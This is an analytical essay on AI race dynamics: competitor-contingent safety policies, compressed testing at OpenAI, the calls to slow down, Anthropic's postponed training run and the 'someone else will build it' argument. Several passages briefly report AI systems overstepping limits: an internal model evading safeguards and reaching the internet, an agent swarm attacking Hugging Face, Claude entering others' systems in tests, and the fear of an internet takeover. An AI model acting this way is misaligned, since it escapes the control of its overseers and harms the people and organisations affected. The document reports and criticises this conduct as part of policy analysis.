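Anthropic said that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful companies would lose influence. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

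In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. A company without rivals would also have trouble with unclear tests and determined thieves, but it could wait for better tests and security without losing ground to competitors.

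Anthropic's new policy also requires a detailed risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the company's risks than before, but they have a weaker promise to hold it to.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers also make competitor-contingent commitments, which are safety promises they may relax if rivals don't keep similar ones. Some state this condition openly, while others get much the same effect by comparing their models with what is already available.

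| Developer and date | How rivals affect the promise | Limits on relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | It must confirm the change, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it adopts its own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | No comparable conditions |
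| Meta, February 2025 | Its thresholds cover only severe harms that its model would "uniquely enable" | None needed, because a rival's release can change the result by itself |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It will follow some industry recommendations if it is confident that relevant rivals are doing so | Its own plans apply whatever rivals do |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | A stronger rival model can move its own model into a less strict tier | Every open-weight release still needs a safety assessment |

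OpenAI's version is the easiest to check because the company has to say when it uses the exception, and critics can then ask whether the rival's system really was dangerous and unprotected. A company with a promise like Meta's could become more permissive without announcing anything, since its own model might no longer "uniquely" enable a harm once another developer releases a new model.

Anthropic's policy also commits the company to delay development if its leaders think both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to *Time*. The July 2026 version of the policy still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

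A conditional promise such as "I will be careful if you are" can help rivals cooperate, so making one isn't always a retreat from caution. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can persuade companies to hold back now. But the promise has to reward careful rivals, not only free the company from its duties when a rival is careless. Otherwise, one bad release could lead companies across the industry to loosen their safeguards.

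### Less time for tests

Journalists have documented shorter testing times mainly at OpenAI. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. It presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The company acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

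In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's o3 had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. Eight people familiar with the process described the testing as less thorough and linked this to pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Automation can legitimately shorten testing, because a computer can run in an hour what once took a team a month. But some dangers take time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers had discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The reports rely on anonymous sources and describe one company, so they can't show whether testing time fell across the industry. They are good evidence that competition shortened tests at that company, because people close to the work gave it as the reason.

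### Pressures in China

Chinese developers compete fiercely on price. In May 2024, after DeepSeek offered a cheap new model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and within hours Baidu made two of its models free. Publishing a model's weights adds to the pressure, because other companies can then run the model on their own computers and sell access for little more than it costs to run. The developer's advantage may last only until somebody publishes a better model. This competition gives Chinese companies a reason to release often and leaves them less money for work that customers don't see.

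American export controls also leave Chinese developers short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The Chinese developers Graylin met in Shanghai complained that the shortage limited their safety testing. But it also slows training, and therefore the race.

The Chinese government wants AI used throughout the economy. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Such targets push companies to make cheap, widely used products rather than try to build superintelligence first. The government can also order a company to slow down, as Kendra Schaefer has noted.

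These pressures are real, but their effect on safety is harder to establish than in OpenAI's case. No source has described a Chinese company shortening a particular test because of a rival, as the *Financial Times*' sources did with OpenAI. And in the autumn of 2026, while the price war and chip shortage continued, Tencent published its system card, DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment and Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability, even though competition made these steps harder.

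### Pressures in Europe

In Europe, the main fear is falling behind, and it has affected lawmakers at least as much as developers. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The final Act still imposed binding duties on developers of these models.

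In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, Mistral among them, asked the European Commission to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years, including the duties for general-purpose models. They warned that complicated rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The EU later postponed its rules on high-risk uses but not those on the most capable models, so the fear of falling behind weakened the law less where severe risks are concerned.

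Developers everywhere fear that a rival will release first, and most depend on investors who expect growth. American, Chinese and European companies can all point to a foreign competitor when they ask their own government for lighter rules. Other pressures vary more by country. Chinese companies are the most affected by the chip shortage, state targets and competition from free copies of their own models, although Mistral and Amazon also face some of that competition. American companies are trying to stay ahead, and their government doesn't want to lose its lead over China. Anthropic also has public shareholders to satisfy. European companies have less money and a smaller share of the market, so a fixed cost such as a safety team is a bigger burden for them.

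### The calls to slow down

Competition seems to leave developers some choice, since their leaders have offered to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that four of them did so within nine hours on September 12, 2026. Musk and Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within three hours, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, endorsed its general direction that evening. In February, Semafor had reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that one company could slow down without regulation.

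Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called building AI too fast "reckless". He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments seek agreements with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult, since competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety,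 according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he also warned that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over China. The estimates of that lead discussed earlier range from about three to ten months. Unless the United States can extend its lead, most of the time he wants would have to come from an agreement with China.

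Others doubted the motives behind the calls to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise their calls would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares. The leader gains most if everybody slows down together, because it keeps its place. But that doesn't make the proposal wrong, and it doesn't explain why Musk, whose company was behind, agreed.

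### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic partly met Sacks' challenge on November 30, when it announced that it had postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

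Raschka found that the best open model trailed Anthropic's by 93 days. The six-week delay was a little under half of that, so Anthropic risked a noticeable part of its lead, although a late start doesn't always mean a late release. Amodei stressed that no security incident had forced the decision. OpenAI's delay in September is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint because it came after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet.

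Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". A careful company's success is meant to make others copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that by competing to build the best models, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build dangerous ones faster. Both effects could be real, and the six-week delay doesn't show which is larger.

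### Whether customers and investors reward safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the market can reward careful companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers. Amodei is not a neutral source, and Mowshowitz notes that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

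Customers are most likely to reward the kinds of safety they can see. A business wants an agent that follows instructions and doesn't lie, so it may pay more for one. A safeguard against biological weapons protects strangers, and an honest customer mostly notices it when the model occasionally refuses a harmless request. Those refusals give customers a reason to choose a less restrictive product, as Hugging Face did when it turned to a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in.

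The evidence on investors is also mixed. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record and began trading on November 19 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei had called for a slowdown two months earlier, and investors still bought the shares. But Anthropic announced its training delay only after the sale, so the sale can't show that investors would buy shares in a slower company. Altman seems to expect investors to be less patient. He said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

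### What competition caused and what it only excused

Competition causes a lapse if the developer would have taken the precaution without rivals. Outsiders can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the precaution would have significantly delayed the developer or made its model much less capable, and whether the decision to skip it followed a particular move by a rival.

OpenAI's week of tests for GPT-4o was probably a lapse caused by competition. More testing would have meant missing the launch date, and the launch came a day before Google's event. The shorter tests of o3 were probably also such a lapse, if the *Financial Times*' sources were right.

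Competition explains much less well why developers skip precautions that take little time. A company doesn't fall behind its rivals by publishing a whistleblowing policy or test results it already has. Chip shortages may limit how many tests a Chinese developer can run, but not whether it publishes the results. Mistral is smaller than its American rivals, but Cohere and Naver are also some way behind the leaders, and both published safety frameworks.

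A race to release also doesn't explain why OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July without monitoring them, since it apparently had no upcoming launch of those models. A general habit of hurrying may still have played a part, as California alleges.

Anthropic's policy change is harder to classify. Competition clearly influenced it, but the company was responding to a situation it expected, not one that had happened. Nine months later it delayed a training run on its own, which shows that a leading developer can withstand a short pause without an agreement. The old promise could have required a much longer pause, lasting until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic could reasonably say that it could survive a six-week pause but not a two-year one. But it could still have promised to pause for a fixed period whenever its safeguards fell behind, so competition doesn't explain why it gave up the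 whole promise instead of limiting the length of the pause.

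## Whether "someone else will build it" justifies the risk

Competition can explain why a developer took a risk without excusing it, just as a driver who speeds because everyone else does is still driving too fast. Developers need a better reason, and many argue that somebody else would build the same AI anyway, with less care. If they are right, taking part might make the world safer, which would be a good answer to the fourth question about recklessness, why the developer is running the risk.

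The full argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not this developer does.
2. The others would build it less safely.
3. A careful developer at the front of the field makes a good outcome more likely.
4. By taking part, the careful developer doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.

Therefore, it is not reckless to take part.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

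On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had left Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, adding that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI did not grasp the stakes, and that people at Anthropic did but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

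Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), so he had little time to learn how its leaders thought. But colleagues who stayed confirmed part of his account. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Evan Hubinger also backed Coxon but stressed that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

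Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

### Whether somebody will build it anyway

If one of the dozen or so companies at or near the frontier quit, the rest would very probably carry on. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable".

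Karpf replies that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because laws affect which technologies are profitable. The two men may be talking about different things. One company almost certainly can't stop AI by leaving the field, but companies and governments might be able to slow it down together. Nolan reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, four of the industry's leaders backed a slower pace.

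Scientists have held back before. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments. Researchers largely complied until the following year, when scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, in California. Holding back was easier for them than it would be for AI developers, because few laboratories could do the work and companies had little money at stake.

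Even if somebody is bound to build very powerful AI eventually, the date isn't fixed. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A developer that says "someone else will build it" still has to explain why it should build such AI now.

Believing that the race can't be stopped can also make it harder to stop, because a company that has given up on an agreement has little reason to seek one. Amodei criticises people who believe that doom is inevitable partly because that belief, too, is "self-fulfilling".

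### Whether the others would be less careful

The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic highest, which gives this premise some support. But OpenAI came a fairly close second, and it would probably take Anthropic's place at the front if Anthropic stopped building frontier models. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after the institute gathered its evidence, probably widens the gap between the two companies, although Claude had also entered other organisations' systems during tests.

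No developer is a neutral judge of its rivals. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes this bias inside Anthropic, where Zarkesh worked from October 2024 to the summer of 2026 and came to lead a research infrastructure team. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of other developers, so the better it thinks of them, the harder its own speed is to defend. Employees who see themselves as altruists also have a personal reason to resist that conclusion. Zarkesh did not fully notice this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

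OpenAI gave its critics at least one reason to reconsider when it published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which developers usually guard closely. Rivals could use such figures to agree on a limit to the pace of progress. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an "olive branch", while accepting that OpenAI may expect such a limit to benefit it. The figures are only a rough guide to danger, because later training and safeguards also affect how much harm a model can do.

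### Whether a careful leader improves the outcome

Some of Anthropic's critics accept that it has done good. Zarkesh credits it with valuable alignment research, precedents for openness and help with regulation. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but thinks that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that its commercial success gives it influence over policy.

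Project Glasswing is the clearest example of a benefit that required a frontier model. Anthropic could give defenders an early chance to find flaws because it had built a model unusually good at hacking before its rivals. But defenders needed the head start partly because developers were building such models.

Many of the other benefits don't depend on being first. A company in third place can still publish safety research or a whistleblowing policy. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei accepts that his "Race to the Top" still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He argues that it works better for the leader, so the extra influence gained by moving from, say, third place to first needs justifying.

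A lead could also give the leading developer time for safety work, if it is willing to give up some of that lead. CA23 interprets Anthropic's strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to pause and work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Amodei denies that the company is trying to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Either way, a month is far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

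Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, adds that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. A careful leader could solve the remaining problems if they mostly require competence and concern for safety, but even the most careful company might fail if nobody yet knows how to control very powerful AI.

### Whether taking part speeds up the race

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zarkesh lists three ways Anthropic has accelerated the field: it has advanced the frontier, Chinese developers have distilled its models, and its progress has pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

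By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a feedback loop that such shifts can create. When companies loosen their commitments, development speeds up, which gives them a reason to loosen the commitments further.

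In its defence, Anthropic can point to occasions when it gave up some of its lead, most recently by postponing a training run. It can also argue that OpenAI and Google would have raced each other without it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless developer builds very powerful AI first, but 10% if a careful one does. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has a 40% chance of coming first, the risk is

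0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

Joining lowers the risk by four percentage points. But now suppose the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work, which adds five points to both figures:

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 25% = 21%.

The careful developer has made the world slightly more dangerous, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals in the first calculation and much safer in the second. Nobody knows the real numbers, because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic.

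The calculation compares only joining the race with staying out, so even the better result, 16%, doesn't settle whether the developer acted well. The developer could also join and move more slowly, or join and use its position to win limits on everyone. If an agreement would cut the risk to 5%, a developer that could help bring it about can't justify a 16% risk by pointing out that 20% would be worse.

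The argument also applies only to the decision to build frontier models. A developer might be right to build them and still be reckless if it tests one without monitoring it. Monitoring would barely slow the developer down, so fear of a careless rival is no reason to skip it.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

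*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The Center also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral promises to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The contrast between Anthropic's warnings and its sales pitch is good evidence that it knows of the danger, and the change to its policy is documented. But the lobbying charge matters most in judging whether competition excuses the risk, because a company can't justify racing on the grounds that its rivals are unrestrained if it helps defeat the laws that would restrain them.

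The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Mowshowitz examined a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted and found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he did not think it clearly better than no bill. But in November, Amodei publicly proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement.

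The signatories rarely agree about AI. They include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and the founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development. Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed too. So did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. So distrust of Anthropic isn't confined to one camp. But the signatories could hardly have agreed on what the company should do instead, since some want AI development to stop and others want it to go faster.

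Some of them have their own interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, while Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, depends on open models. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. These interests are a reason to check the charges, as with Marks's criticism of Grok 4.

The coalition also calls Anthropic's pursuit of power reckless, which is a different charge from taking an unjustified risk of harm. People can reasonably object to one company having so much power even if its models are safe.

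### Soares's criticism and Anthropic's defence

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement and published a more precise criticism the next day, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He wrote that he didn't know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

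Soares doubted that Amodei was doing so. In September, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon almost immediately denied. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A leader who wants governments to act on a danger makes it harder for them to act by sounding unsure that the danger is serious.

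Anthropic answered Coxon by citing "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and its testing for dangerous abilities. A spokesperson added that the company wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to coordinate the pace of its releases.

Amodei gives a fuller defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can reduce it both in its own models and, by example, in everyone else's. He opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

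Amodei is right that developers' choices affect the risk. His promise to stop would be more credible if Anthropic specified in advance what evidence would make it stop and let outsiders judge whether that evidence had appeared. Otherwise the decision belongs to people who would lose a great deal of money and influence by stopping.

### When everyone makes the same argument

Companies make this argument about rival companies, and governments make it about other countries. Amodei makes it about both. American officials want to keep their lead over China. Chinese developers could answer that the United States cut all foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models in June, so a country without its own frontier AI would depend on the US government's goodwill. European executives have asked for lighter rules so that they can catch up with both countries.

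Each side then treats the other's efforts as proof that somebody will build the technology anyway. Suppose the United States and China would each stop if they could be sure that the other had stopped. Neither can check, so both continue. Each is right that the other is continuing, and each blames the other for the risk they are both running.

Developers can't all be right that the others are less careful, because one of them must be the least careful. A developer with no safety framework and no published tests for severe risks has little basis for claiming that its presence makes the field safer. Outsiders should therefore ask for evidence from anyone who makes this claim, including developers in their own country.

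### Glover's bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go hungry again, even though no single bandit has made a difference that any of them could notice.

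Glover thought it absurd that the new method would make the bandits innocent. He argued that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. Each bandit took 100 beans, as many as before. The same reasoning applies to the ten developers in the earlier example, whose small risks added up to a large one.

A developer might answer that it is more like a bandit who knows that another is waiting to take the same beans. If the other bandit would take them at the same time, the villagers are no worse off. Glover took that possibility seriously, and he did not think people should refuse to take part in a harm regardless of the result. But he warned that people who make this excuse often overlook side effects, such as encouraging others to join in. In AI those side effects are large, because rivals learn from a new model what is possible and their investors gain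 a reason to demand a response.

Anthropic claims that its taking part makes things better, which is more ambitious than claiming "it makes no difference". That would be a much better reason for taking part, but it requires more evidence, because the company has to show that it is safer than whoever would replace it and that it hasn't hurried everyone else.

### The choice-of-evils defence

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, sets out the choice-of-evils defence. It justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid a harm, provided that harm is greater than the one the law against the conduct is meant to prevent. The defence isn't available if lawmakers have already dealt with the situation or clearly meant to rule the defence out.

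A developer could try a lesser-evil defence, arguing that building a risky AI is less bad than letting a careless rival build one. No prosecutor has tested this argument, but the conditions of the defence show where it is weak.

*Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that the judge or jury decides which evil was greater, not the people who made the choice. A developer's sincere belief that it would build frontier AI more safely than anyone else would not be enough to justify the risk.

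The defence is also limited for people who helped to create the emergency. Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 17-A, §103. COMPETING HARMS* follows the Code closely here. People who were reckless in bringing about the situation, or in judging that their conduct was necessary, can't use the defence against a charge that requires only recklessness. The same applies to negligence. Suppose a man recklessly starts a grass fire, then burns down a neighbour's barn to stop the flames from reaching a village. He could use the defence against a charge of burning the barn on purpose, but not against a charge of burning it recklessly.

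By analogy, a developer that carelessly helped to start or speed up the race can't cite the race as a defense against a charge of recklessness. Anthropic may still have a case, because OpenAI and Google were already competing when it was founded, but Amodei and Zarkesh disagree about whether it then made the race much worse. The limit also covers people who misjudge whether their conduct is necessary. If a company never seriously checked whether its rivals were as careless as it assumed, or whether they would accept a joint limit, its mistake could itself be reckless or negligent.

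Some states are stricter. Hawaii State Legislature's *§703-302 Choice of evils* requires the harm to be imminent, and Delaware, according to PocketLaw's *Justification*, also requires that the defendant did not cause the situation through their own fault. A rival's model that might escape human control in three years would probably not be imminent enough. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general version of the defence. Lawmakers seem to distrust people who decide for themselves that they had to endanger others.

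### What would make the argument credible

Any developer or government can claim to be a reluctant participant, but a sincere one should behave differently from one that simply wants to win.

| Claim | Conduct that would support it |
|---|---|
| Somebody will build it anyway | Offer to slow down if rivals do, and let outsiders check |
| The others are less careful | Let independent assessors compare everyone, and revise the claim when rivals improve |
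| Being in front makes AI safer | Announce in advance how it will use its lead, then use it that way |
| Taking part doesn't speed up the race much | Accept costly delays, and stop promoting speed to investors |

Accepting verified limits that also bind rivals is the most telling of these, because such limits remove the problem the developer complains about. If a company believes it races only because others do, it should welcome a rule that slows everyone, even if it would lose first place. A company that supports limits only when they would preserve its lead probably wants the lead for its own sake.

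Zarkesh points out that every method of pacing AI development would favour some companies over others, and that developers can always find reasonable objections to any particular method. So a developer that rejects a proposal should say which alternative it would accept, and should propose measures that could take effect in time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised Amodei for wanting to start with transparency laws when he expected powerful AI within one or two years. His November proposals, which include speed limits, fit his forecast better.

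Outsiders also need a way to check what a developer says. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. It did so without waiting for its rivals, which supports its claim to be a reluctant racer. xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral could strengthen their cases in the same way.

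Governments can apply the same test to themselves. An American official who says that China would never honour a limit should propose one that inspectors could verify, such as a cap on the computing power for a single training run, and offer to let Chinese experts check American data centres on equal terms. A Chinese official who blames the race on Washington should make the same offer. The incident hotline the White House has taken steps to set up with Beijing is useful, but it doesn't limit AI development. If one government made a serious, checkable offer and the other refused to discuss it, the first would have a much better case for continuing, though it would still have to test and contain its models.
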